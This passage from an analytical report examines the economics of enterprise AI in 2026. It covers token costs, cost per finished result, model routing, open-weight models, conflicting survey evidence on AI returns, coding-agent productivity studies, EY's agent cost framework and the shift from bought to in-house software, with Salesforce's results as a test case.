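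Smékal reaches a similar conclusion by breaking down the cost. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. New input made up 13.4% of the cost and reused input 35.5%. Smékal therefore argues that companies should try to reduce the number of steps instead of trimming input. That seems right for new input, but new and reused input together came to almost half the cost, and an agent that avoids opening irrelevant files saves money on every later step. The split also depends on the model and its prices. Bai and colleagues found that reused input was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

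### The cost of a finished result

Everything so far lowers the cost of an attempt, but a company needs results. If each attempt costs c in tokens and h in human checking, and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is

cost per finished result = (c + h) / p

because a company needs 1/p attempts on average. The formula assumes that someone catches every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance as the last.

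One model might cost $0.50 per attempt and succeed 40% of the time, while another costs $1.00 and succeeds 90% of the time.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per result if checking is free | $1.25 | $1.11 |
| Cost per result with $2 of checking per attempt | $6.25 | $3.33 |

Checking is nearly free when software can do it, for example by running tests on code. The two models then cost about the same per result, and a small price cut would make the cheap one less expensive. When a person spends $2 worth of time checking each attempt, the cheap model costs almost twice as much per result. It would still cost more if its tokens were free, because checking alone would cost $2 / 0.4 = $5 per result.

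A company that skips the checks doesn't pay for checking, but instead pays to correct the wrong answers that reach customers. If each correction costs $20, the cheap model costs $12.50 per task on average and the expensive one $3.

A model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so relying on retries costs more than the formula predicts. If the model can't solve a task at all, the cost per result has no upper limit, which is another reason for stopping rules.

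McKinsey agrees that companies should manage the cost of a completed outcome instead of the cost of tokens, and suggests measures such as cost per claim processed. Neely reports that EY advises companies to include integration, cybersecurity, training and other costs too. Few dashboards are likely to show these costs, because they don't appear on the model provider's bill.

### Sending easy tasks to cheaper models

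Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. Token prices vary 80-fold, so the potential savings are large. IDC says routing cuts the cost per token by 30% to 60%, but the article doesn't explain how IDC calculated this.

Cost per token is also the wrong measure here because it can overstate savings. A company might move 70% of its work to a model that costs a quarter as much per token but uses twice as many tokens for the same work. Its cost per token would fall by 62%, but its bill would fall by only 35%.

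Routing can work in two ways. A router may guess in advance which tasks are easy, or a company may try the cheap model first and pass its failures on to the expensive one. Trying the cheap model first pays only if

c + h < p × D

where D is what it would cost to get the result from the expensive model alone. In the example above with free checking, an attempt with the cheap model costs $0.50 and saves 40% of $1.11, or $0.44, so it isn't worth making. At $0.10 an attempt it would be, and the average cost per result would drop from $1.11 to $0.77. With $2 of checking, though, the company should go straight to the expensive model even at that price.

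This changes when the tasks are easy. If the $0.10 model succeeds 95% of the time and the $1.00 model 99%, trying the cheaper model first saves about a quarter, even with $2 of checking. The savings therefore depend largely on how well the company can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Switching models halfway through a task adds to the cost because the new model has to read the whole history at full price.

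Among technology company leaders surveyed by KPMG, 90% said access to lower-cost, high-quality models would influence their AI strategy over the next six months, up 40 percentage points from the previous quarter. Among the 204 US leaders KPMG surveyed across all industries, the share was 68%.

### Open-weight models

Some of the cheapest models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Hosting companies can therefore compete to sell access to the same model. Smékal, for example, ran Kimi K3 through the cloud company Modal. McKinsey recommends open-weight models for tasks simple enough not to need the most capable models.

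A company can also run an open-weight model on hardware it owns or rents. It then needs enough use to justify the fixed cost, and staff to maintain the system and replace the model when a better one comes out.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which has become a political problem for American companies. In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees wrote that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive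 infrastructure, and building up American open models.

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep its data away from the developer, but it can't fully inspect what the developer trained the model to do. Being forced to switch models is also a financial risk. If a Chinese model saves a company $20,000 a month and replacing it would cost $500,000, the company needs 25 months of savings to cover the switch. A supplier to the federal government has more reason to worry about this than a restaurant chain does. Either could reduce the risk by testing a second model in advance, in line with McKinsey's advice that companies stay able to move work between models.

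### Contracts and total savings

Large customers can negotiate discounts by committing to a minimum spend. With a 15% discount on $1 million of tokens, a company pays $850,000 whether or not it uses them all, so the deal saves money only if it uses more than 85% of them. The company can also lose out if it fixes a price and list prices then fall. A customer that had locked in 15% off the old $10 price of a top model would pay $8.50 per million input tokens today, while new customers pay the list price of $8. A discount on the current list price avoids this problem. McKinsey says leading organisations cut their unit costs by 10% to 20% through better sourcing and accountability, and it advises against rigid commitments.

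McKinsey estimates that careful management can save a total of 20% to 30% of AI costs. About a third of the organisations it surveyed said they had already saved that much. If this figure comes from its survey of 75 people, it represents about 25 respondents, and McKinsey doesn't appear to have checked their estimates. The 20% to 30% range is plausible, given how much caching and lower reasoning effort can save, but nobody has measured it in a controlled comparison of whole companies.

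Three measures that each save 20% reduce a bill by 49% rather than 60%, because each applies only to what the previous ones left. Growth in use can also offset the savings. Most companies in McKinsey's survey expected their AI spending to rise by at least 25% over the next year. If a company cuts its costs by a quarter while its use grows by a quarter, its bill falls by only 6%. If its use grew 4.5 times, as Bain found for 2025, the same saving at constant prices would still leave its bill more than three times as large.

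## What counts as value from AI

EY's third premise is that token costs are shifting executives' focus from adopting AI to getting value from it. Nearly all the leaders EY polled said they already had a positive return on AI. But in a much larger survey, more than half of chief executives said AI had neither raised their revenue nor lowered their costs. Both groups could be right, because people use "value" to mean anything from an hour saved to a rise in company profit.

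### From adoption to profit

A hypothetical company employs 100 people to write bids for building contracts. It gives all of them an AI tool, which costs $50,000 a month in tokens.

| Measure | What it counts | Result per month |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Who has the tool | All 100 employees |
| Use | How much they use it | $50,000 of tokens |
| Time saved | Hours no longer needed for the same work | 3,200 hours |
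| Output | Work finished | 1,250 bids, up from 1,000 |
| Return on investment (ROI) | Gain minus cost, divided by cost | −100% |
| Company profit | Earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) | Down $50,000 |

The staff can now do their old work in four fifths of the time, and they spend the spare hours writing 250 more bids. But competitors have bought similar tools, and customers aren't putting up more buildings. The company wins the same number of contracts and pays the same salaries, so its profit falls by the cost of the tool.

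The company could still report a positive return. If it values the 3,200 hours at $50 each, the gain is $160,000, none of which it receives as cash, and the return is (160,000 − 50,000) / 50,000 = 220%.

The company could also ask what would have happened without the tool. Fisher (2026), in *AI is not exempt from the laws of cost-benefit analysis*, recommends comparing the return on AI with the return on another way of getting the same result. Suppose that without the tool, the company would have lost ten contracts to the competitors' extra bids, each worth $10,000 in profit. The tool then gained the company $100,000, a return of 100%, even though profit is lower than before anyone had such tools. This is the right calculation for deciding whether to keep the tool, but it requires estimating how many contracts the company would have lost without it.

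### Why the surveys disagree

In EY's spring 2026 survey, 98% of leaders at organisations investing in AI said they had seen a positive ROI from their AI initiatives, compared with 97% a year earlier.

McKinsey's 2026 survey had much less positive results on company profit. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed some of their company's EBIT to AI. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to it and called its impact "significant". Both shares had barely changed in a year; the first was 39% in 2025, according to NTD's *Majority of CEOs Not Seeing Financial Benefit From AI Deployment* (2026). But 80% of the respondents who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive.

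PwC, another Big Four accounting firm, surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries in autumn 2025. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports that 12% had seen both higher revenue and lower costs from AI and 56% had seen neither, which leaves about a third with one but not the other.

Accenture asked in July 2026 about "reportable" business value, meaning sustained value that a company can report to its board. According to CIO Dive (2026), 23% of companies had it, down from 32% earlier in the year.

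| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ROI from AI initiatives | 98% | About 529 US leaders |
| AI improved their own productivity | 80% | McKinsey respondents who use AI at work |
| AI delivers meaningful business value | 76% | 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries |
| Any EBIT from AI | 37% | 1,719 people at all levels |
| Reportable business value | 23% | Companies in Accenture's July survey |
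| Higher revenue and lower costs | 12% | 4,454 chief executives |
| Established ROI | 7% | 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries |
| At least 5% of EBIT from AI, and "significant" value | About 6% | 1,719 people at all levels |

In KPMG's global survey in spring 2026, 76% of leaders said AI was delivering meaningful business value, but only 7% reported an established ROI, according to *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026). Both figures come from the same sample, so differences in country, rank or company size can't explain the 69-point gap. Most of it must come from what KPMG asked leaders to report, and the same is probably true of much of the gap between EY's results and those of the other surveys.

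Under EY's wording, a company with ten AI projects can say it has seen a positive return from its initiatives even if only one of them paid off. If each project independently had a one-in-three chance of earning more than it cost, 98% of such companies would have at least one success, though many of them would have lost money on AI overall.

McKinsey's EBIT question covers the whole company, so a real gain from one tool may not show up in the answers. Suppose the bidding company makes $5 million a month in operating profit and the tool adds $50,000 after costs. The return on the tool is 100%, but the gain is only 1% of profit. That is far below McKinsey's 5% threshold and too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation. Tinkoff and colleagues report that respondents who saw no effect on company profit still cited gains in particular departments. About four in ten of those whose organisations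 used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there, but most of them put the cut at 10% or less.

Respondents' rank may add to the gap. Chief executives see the whole company's accounts, while senior vice presidents may know only the projects in one division, including some they approved. Chief executives were willing to give bad news. PwC found that 22% of them said AI had raised their costs, while 26% said it had lowered them.

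### What 98% can tell us

When almost all leaders say AI creates value at their companies, you can't use their answers to tell where it does and where it doesn't. Suppose AI creates value at 40 of every 100 companies, and the leaders of all 40 say so. If 98 of the 100 leaders say yes, 58 of them run companies where AI doesn't create value. A yes then raises the chance that AI creates value at a given company from 40% to about 41%. This problem adds to the survey biases described earlier, and a larger or more honest sample wouldn't remove it.

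The 98% figure is also useless for tracking a shift toward value, because it can hardly rise. It does indicate that very few senior leaders regard their AI spending as a complete failure, which fits the finding that many more were expanding their rollouts than reducing them.

In KPMG's next global survey, Fisher reports, 89% of leaders claimed value from AI, but only 12% said they consistently assessed that value against its cost across the organisation. At least 77% therefore claimed value without consistently making that comparison. KPMG collected the answers between 23 July and 26 August, according to its *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), so EY announced the turn to value while the survey was under way. If executives had already made that turn, the share consistently assessing value against cost should have been much higher than 12%.

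Surveys from the summer of 2026 show more adoption of AI but no clear growth in measured value. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any EBIT from it stayed flat. Muqsit Ashraf of Accenture told CIO Dive that companies had rolled out tools that produced "local productivity" without affecting enterprise profit. Executives may well have changed their priorities in 2026, and the results could take another year or more to appear in company accounts.

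The fall in Accenture's figure from 32% to 23% could be a sign of progress, because a company that starts counting token costs, or asks its finance department to confirm the savings, may withdraw a claim it made six months earlier. It could equally mean that rising costs wiped out some returns, or that different companies answered.

PwC avoided that last problem by asking 351 of the same chief executives about AI's impact again between 15 May and 22 June 2026. According to PwC's *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026), 18% reported lower costs, 4% higher revenue and 9% both, a total close to that of eight months earlier. But about half of the executives had changed their answer between positive, neutral and negative impact in that time.

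PwC interprets this as value moving between companies. Some value probably did move, but unreliable answers would produce the same pattern. A chief executive who has no firm measurement and must guess whether AI lowered costs may answer differently from one survey to the next, even if the company's results stay the same. Such guessing is likely to be common because so few companies compare value with cost.

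### Do heavier spenders get better returns?

In EY's survey, 45% of leaders whose organisations committed at least a quarter of their budget to AI reported a significant return in cybersecurity, compared with 32% of leaders whose organisations committed less. For customer satisfaction, the figures were 41% and 31%.

Heavier spending could cause better returns. A company may need to pay for clean data, training and software connections before any AI project works well. If it stops halfway, it has spent the money without getting the benefits. A larger budget also lets a company try more projects and expand the ones that succeed.

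More companies can report a "significant" return without the return per dollar being any higher. If one company spends $1 million on AI and gets back $1.5 million, its ROI is 50%. If another spends $10 million and gets back $12 million, its ROI is only 20%, but it has made $2 million instead of $0.5 million, and its leaders might well call that more significant.

Good returns could just as plausibly lead to higher spending. A company whose early AI projects went well has good reason to spend more on the next ones. A well-run company might also both spend more and get more from whatever it buys. Suppose 60% of well-run companies and 20% of the others report a significant return in cybersecurity, whatever they spend. If 62.5% of heavy spenders are well run but only 30% of the rest are, 45% of heavy spenders and 32% of the rest will report a significant return. These figures match EY's survey,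 even though spending has no effect in this example.

Big spenders also have a motive to report success, since a leader who has committed a quarter of the organisation's budget to AI would be embarrassed to call the result insignificant. Cybersecurity leaves that leader plenty of room for optimism because, as Fisher points out, its benefits are mostly preventive. If an AI system costing $300,000 a year lowers the annual chance of a $20 million breach from 5% to 3%, it saves an average of $400,000 a year, a return of 33%. But in 95 years out of 100 there would have been no breach with or without the system, so the company can't learn much from its own experience about whether the estimate was right.

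Both gaps could also be due to chance, because EY doesn't give the sizes of the two groups.

Other surveys disagree about how much spending matters. In McKinsey's survey, high performers were more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. But Tara Balakrishnan, one of the McKinsey consultants behind the survey, writes that their advantage "cannot be reduced to budget". Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) goes further. It describes a leading 11% of organisations that stand out "not through greater investment or broader deployment" but through the way they build AI into their operations.

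These comparisons have the same weakness as EY's, because successful companies may also find it easier to redesign their work. PwC found that companies applying AI widely to products, services and customer experiences had profit margins nearly four percentage points higher, but more profitable companies can also afford more AI. None of these surveys assigned AI budgets at random. Without that, or at least a record of whether the higher spending or the higher returns came first, a company can't conclude from EY's figures that doubling its AI budget would improve its returns.

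### From more code to more software

Output is easiest to check directly in programming, because software companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other people or programs review before someone merges it.

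The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

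Token spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19.

However, if a developer costs $250,000 a year, or about $20,800 a month, the combined cost of salary and tokens per pull request fell from about $800 to $490. A twentyfold increase in the token bill can therefore be worthwhile, provided that the extra changes are worth as much as the old ones and reviewing them costs no more.

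Neither condition is certain. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review replaced some human review. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is reassuring, although developers only revert mistakes that somebody notices. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra changes weren't just old ones split into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues write that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

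*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure how three generations of AI tools affected output. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

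The researchers put the difference down to bottlenecks in the work that people still do. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither is any use without more of the other, and the higher it is, the more easily extra AI can make up for scarce human work. In a standard formula with equal weight on each, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

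output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. But if the company also gets 20% more out of the human part, by speeding up testing or approvals for example, output rises by 47%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a company that has already bought plenty of tokens may gain more from fixing its approval process than from buying more. In MIT Sloan's account of the study, Demirer similarly advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time.

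Releasing more software doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue. When Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, they found that somewhat more new apps were appearing but that people weren't using apps any more than before. The new apps may be taking users from old ones, or hardly anyone may be using them. Either way, they would add little to the industry's total profits, although a company could still profit by taking customers from its rivals.

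Uber has had the same difficulty. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he thought Uber might still be shipping more (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). AI may not be producing useful features, or Uber may have no way to count them yet, and the two problems call for different remedies.

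### Tokenmaxxing

Companies that can't measure the value of AI are tempted to measure its use instead, as Uber did with its leaderboard, because their bills already show the token count. KPMG surveyed 204 US leaders in spring 2026 and found that 41% would consider tokenmaxxing to encourage AI use, 22% were opposed and 37% were neutral.

Ranking engineers by token use runs into Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Tokens are an especially bad target because they are a cost. Suppose two engineers use an agent to fix the same bug. One points it to the right file, and it finishes in 50 steps after reading about 3 million tokens. The other makes a vague request, and the agent takes 100 steps and reads 11 million tokens. The second engineer has wasted the company's money but ranks far higher on a leaderboard of token use. Edwige Sacco, KPMG's head of workforce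 innovation, warns that the practice rewards "activity over outcomes" and undermines a company's culture in the long term.

Pull requests can also be a poor target, but each one is a piece of work that somebody can inspect. A company that rewards token use directly also can't tell afterwards how much of the demand was real.

There is a reasonable case for encouraging use anyway, because people learn what AI is good for by trying it. Much of what they try at first will fail, so the costs come before the benefits. As an earlier example of such a delay, he and his colleagues mention the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work and taught new skills.

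Their results partly support this argument. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and most of the remaining gain went to developers who had used it more over time. In their stricter model, developers who had accumulated ten times as many AI-written lines produced about 6% more pull requests. When they grouped developers by AI use, the heaviest quarter roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

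But productive developers write more code of every kind, including AI-written code, so heavy AI use may be as much a result of high output as a cause of it. The average gain was 32% three months after a developer started using AI, 27% after six and 41% after nine. If practice alone taught people to use AI well, the gain would probably have risen more steadily.

The developers in that study had no token limits, but their target was finished changes, and meeting it didn't require them to use up tokens. The argument for early use therefore supports generous access and time to experiment, which a company can offer without a leaderboard. The company can also decide in advance how much extra value would justify the expense. If it allows each employee an extra $500 of tokens a month for six months, it spends $3,000 per employee on learning, and each employee must then produce an extra $250 of value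 a month to repay that within a year.

### EY's method for the return on agents

EY published its own answer to the measurement problem, *Agentic AI ROI* (Daco, 2026), on 21 September 2026, eight weeks after the survey. The paper, by EY-Parthenon's chief economist, is the second in a series on the total cost of agents. It starts with the full cost of AI, then covers value, growth and payback, which is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost.

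The first paper, *Unlocking agentic value*, divides that cost into seven parts. EY says companies typically budget for only the first three. The amounts below are invented, except for the token bill, which is a year at the $12,000 a month in EY's customer-service example.

| Cost of an agent | Typically in budgets | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and other charges for calling a model | Yes | $144,000 |
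| Subscriptions and licences | Yes | $20,000 |
| Platform infrastructure, often cloud | Yes | $16,000 |
| Governance, such as risk controls and insurance | No | $60,000 |
| Organisational change, such as retraining and human oversight | No | $120,000 |
| Expected failures and recovery | No | $40,000 |
| Possible taxes on AI agents | No | $0 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

If the agent brings in $500,000 a year, its return is 247% on tokens alone, 178% on the budgeted costs and 25% on the full cost. If $90,000 of the organisational change cost is one-time retraining, the agent costs $310,000 a year to run, which leaves $190,000 a year. The retraining then pays for itself in just under six months, and the second-year return is 61%.

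EY's list of seven costs gives another reason to doubt the 98%. If the same agent produced a gain of $350,000 instead of $500,000, it would show a return of 94% against the budgeted costs but a loss of 12.5% against the full cost. If EY is right that companies typically leave four of the seven costs out of their budgets, some of the leaders who reported a positive return probably had a loss once all the costs were counted.

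EY also warns that today's token prices may be too low to last, because providers may be absorbing part of the computing costs. In the example with a $500,000 gain, the token bill could rise by 69% before the first-year return disappeared. A company can calculate how large an increase would erase the return on its own agents before it commits to them.

Some of the seven costs are hard to estimate, such as the cost of expected failures. This is the chance of each kind of failure times the damage it would do, and a company with a new agent has little experience of either. EY has a commercial interest in a long list, but companies incur these costs whether or not they count them.

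A company that counts all its costs still has to decide what counts as a gain. If the $500,000 is the value of saved hours that never turn into money, the company would calculate a 25% return on the agent even though the agent lowered the year's profit by $400,000.

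## Building software in-house instead of buying it

Companies can also get value from AI by having it write software they would otherwise rent. EY's last premise is that token costs are pushing companies to do this and to move away from commercial business software. Its survey found that a great many companies are building some software themselves, but it gives little evidence that they are abandoning commercial products. EY has published nothing that links in-house development to token costs.

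| What leaders said | Share |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf software no longer meets their organisation's specific needs | 76% |
| Their organisation views in-house AI-built software as critical | 91% |
| Their organisation has fully deployed or is piloting a programme to build it | 87% |
| AI lets their organisation build software faster than traditional methods | 94% |
| Their organisation's relationship with traditional vendors will change within five years | 95% |
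| Per-seat pricing will become less relevant in their industry within five years | 82% |

EY's figures cover leaders at organisations investing in AI. The 94% seems to cover only those with a programme to build software.

### What companies are building

The 87% includes both companies that have finished rolling out a programme and companies still trying one, so a firm with in-house software in ten departments counts the same as a firm where three people are testing a coding tool. EY hasn't published how many companies are in each group, but TechInformed and EY's Polish release, carried by infoWire.pl, report what kinds of software the companies were making. The last column below multiplies each share by 87% to estimate the share among all organisations investing in AI.

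| Kind of software | Organisations with a programme | All organisations investing in AI (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow and productivity tools for particular teams | 60% | 52% |
| Experimental tools not yet in wide use | 39% | 34% |
| Additions to existing enterprise software | 39% | 34% |
| Replacements for existing enterprise software | 33% | 29% |

Only the last row describes business that a vendor has lost or is about to lose. A company that builds a better reporting screen on top of its accounting software still has to pay for the accounting software, and may find it harder to switch to another product later. infoWire.pl also mentions tools that companies previously lacked the resources to make, and apparently about a third of companies were building them. These tools take little revenue from vendors, because the companies weren't buying them before.

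EY doesn't say whether the 33% were replacing core systems or team tools, so even the replacements could be small. A core system, such as the one that runs payroll or holds customer records, feeds many other programs and has to work every day. A team tool might be a page where the legal department tracks contract renewals, and it might replace a cheap subscription.

The 91% is also hard to interpret because sources differ on what the leaders agreed with. EY's release presents building software as a way for companies to "de-risk their reliance" on vendors, and infoWire.pl reports that the leaders agreed building reduces that reliance. CFO Brew reports only that they called building critical. Without the survey question, readers can't tell whether the leaders gave that motive or EY supplied it.

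### Buying more while building more

TechInformed found that the share of organisations focusing their AI spending on off-the-shelf products rose from 56% in 2025 to 66% in 2026, a larger increase than chance would readily explain.

Many companies must be buying and building at the same time. If 66% focus on off-the-shelf AI and 87% have a programme to build software in-house, at least 53% of organisations do both. Likewise, at least 42% of leaders said both that off-the-shelf software no longer met their organisation's needs and that their organisation was focusing AI investment on off-the-shelf products.

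These leaders' answers can be consistent. The 76% who were dissatisfied were judging software in general, while the 66% were describing where AI money goes. A coding tool such as Claude Code is an off-the-shelf AI product, so a company that buys 500 subscriptions to such a tool so it can write its own software could reasonably report both more buying and more building.

Building and buying have risen together before. In autumn 2024, EY found organisations relying more on off-the-shelf AI platforms, custom systems built in-house and systems built for them by outside vendors. Only their use of acquisitions had fallen. Bartosz Pacuszka, who leads EY Poland's AI technology team, said in the Polish release that the decision no longer comes down to buying or building. He thinks what matters is how well a company combines available technology with its own data and skills. His account fits the survey's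 results better than the American release does.

### Whether token costs are the reason

The best case for EY's explanation starts with the budget, because a company whose token bill doubles has to find the money somewhere, and software licences are a large and visible expense. Some vendors may also resell AI at a markup. If a vendor charges $0.10 for a task that uses $0.04 of tokens, a company with a million such tasks a year could save $60,000 by calling the model from its own software. It could also pick a cheaper model, which the vendor may not allow, and it would escape lock-in, where switching costs so much that a vendor can raise its price at every renewal without losing the customer.

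Coding agents use tokens too, and a finished tool that includes AI uses more every time someone runs it. A company worried mainly about an unpredictable token bill would have good reason to keep its per-seat software licenses.

Software with no AI inside uses no tokens once an agent has written it, so a company could save money by replacing a metered AI product with, for example, an ordinary booking form. EY doesn't report how often companies do this.

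According to CFO Brew, 31% of leaders also cited the higher initial cost of in-house software as a barrier to building it. EY's *Execs double down on AI* says ready-made AI has "a more favorable cost structure" and recommends a blend of built and bought systems. A company following that advice would respond to budget pressure by buying more.

In July 2025, EY reported growth in custom AI systems and said companies wanted to stand out and avoid the "sea of sameness" of popular products. Lieven Van der Veken, one of the McKinsey partners behind the firm's 2026 survey, offers a different explanation. He says many leaders used to assume that AI was beyond their own technology teams and now ask what those teams would need to build it themselves. Better coding tools and growing confidence could explain most of the in-house building, even without concern about token prices.

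EY could use its existing data to check whether leaders who worry about token costs are more likely to report building software in-house. A positive result would be ambiguous, because companies that build a lot of software run up large token bills, which give their leaders more reason to worry.

### Purchases that companies decided against

In a McKinsey survey that asked about behaviour instead of attitudes, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. That is close to the estimate of 29% replacing enterprise software in EY's survey, although EY asked about software companies already had rather than additional purchases they chose not to make.

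| Industry | Decided against at least one purchase | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 41% | 199 |
| Healthcare payers and providers | 39% | 47 |
| Professional services | 38% | 205 |
| Energy and materials | 38% | 153 |
| Financial institutions | 36% | 148 |
| Consumer goods and retail | 29% | 116 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 27% | 95 |
| Insurance | 19% | 40 |
| Public and social sector | 17% | 71 |

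Technology companies unsurprisingly rank highest, since they employ many programmers, and their 24-point lead over the public sector is too wide to be due to chance. Healthcare's high share is less expected, because strict rules on patient data might discourage organizations from building their own software. But healthcare had 47 respondents, so even if they were a random sample, its true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 53%.

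A company that uses 200 software products and builds one small feature counts toward the 32% just as much as one that cancelled plans for a new customer database. McKinsey also didn't report how much the skipped purchases would have cost, which is what a vendor would most want to know.

In *Is that AI agent worth it?*, McKinsey expects companies to buy most of their AI capabilities in the long run. It sees a role for in-house development in three areas: software that connects a company's own data and workflows, agents that are themselves a competitive advantage, and projects a company takes on mainly to learn. It also thinks commercial software designed around agents will take two to four years to mature in many categories. Some of the software companies build now may therefore be a stopgap until good commercial products are available.

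### Seats and renewals at Salesforce

If many companies were abandoning bought software, vendors should be losing revenue. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, is a useful test because much of its business depends on per-user licences. Its revenue rose 13% from a year earlier to $11.63 billion in the quarter to 31 October 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

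Part of that growth came from Salesforce's acquisition of the data management company Informatica, which contributed $470 million, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have been $11.16 billion, 8% or 9% above the $10.3 billion Salesforce (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue had grown 9% in that earlier quarter, so the underlying business grew at about the same rate before and after the spring in which EY's respondents described their building programmes.

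Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts that seats were "durable" and that the company had lengthened its contracts across all segments. Contracted revenue supports his second claim less than one might expect. Salesforce had $65.3 billion under contract, of which $33.6 billion was due within a year, according to a summary of its filing in *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The part due within a year grew by 14%, while the rest grew by about 5%, from $30.1 billion to $31.7 billion. Longer contracts should add most to the revenue due later. The timing of renewals could explain the difference, since a customer's new term enters the total only once the customer signs.

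Salesforce expects revenue to grow by 8% to 10% in the next quarter, less than analysts had predicted, and its shares fell more than 10% after hours. Some of the slowdown is probably because the previous year's figures now include Informatica too, which makes the comparison harder.

When customers leave a software vendor, they raise its revenue attrition, the share of revenue from existing customers that it loses. Salesforce's was around 8% in late 2025, according to the summary in MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A clear rise would be better evidence for EY's premise than any forecast by executives, but it might come late, because if a vendor's customers sign three-year contracts, only about a third of them can leave in any one year.

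Salesforce is also only one vendor, and customer records are a core system. A small vendor whose product does one job for one team is probably at greater risk of being replaced, because most companies with a programme are building that kind of software.

### The future of the per-seat fee

The 82% who expect per-seat pricing to become less relevant could be right even if vendors keep all their customers. A support department might have 100 employees using software that costs $100 a month per seat, for a total of $10,000 a month. If an AI agent takes over 6,000 of the department's 10,000 monthly cases and the company keeps only 40 employees, the vendor's monthly revenue drops to $4,000. If the vendor also charges $1 for each case the agent handles, its revenue returns to $10,000. The customer's total bill is then the same as before, but 60% of it varies with use.

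Salesforce has started to emphasise how much customers use its AI. It stopped publishing separate revenue for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, and instead reported that its AI had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from a restated 4 billion in the previous one (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same counts. Faisal points out that task counts measure use, not how much customers pay.

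Agentforce had passed $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, when Salesforce stopped reporting the figure. That is about 3% of the roughly $46 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects this financial year. Even if usage charges grew very quickly, most of Salesforce's revenue could still come from other sources for several years.

Salesforce has also launched a plugin that lets employees work with its data inside ChatGPT, after similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. If people stop using Salesforce's own interface, a fee for each person who logs in becomes harder to justify. But the prediction that per-seat pricing will become "less relevant" is vague, because a vendor could fulfil it by adding a small usage charge to its per-seat fees. EY's respondents have also overestimated how quickly their own companies' AI spending would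 change. And companies that switch from per-seat to usage-based pricing will get more of the unpredictable bills that worried them.

### A five-year comparison

Whether building saves money depends on costs that continue long after the software works. In this invented example, 200 employees use a workflow tool that costs $40 per seat per month. Two engineers could build a replacement in three months. Each engineer costs $250,000 a year and uses about $850 of tokens a month, roughly what developers used by the end of the study by He and colleagues. Afterwards, upkeep takes a fifth of one engineer's time. The tool has a simple AI feature that each employee uses ten times per working day, and each use costs one cent.

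| Cost over five years | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|
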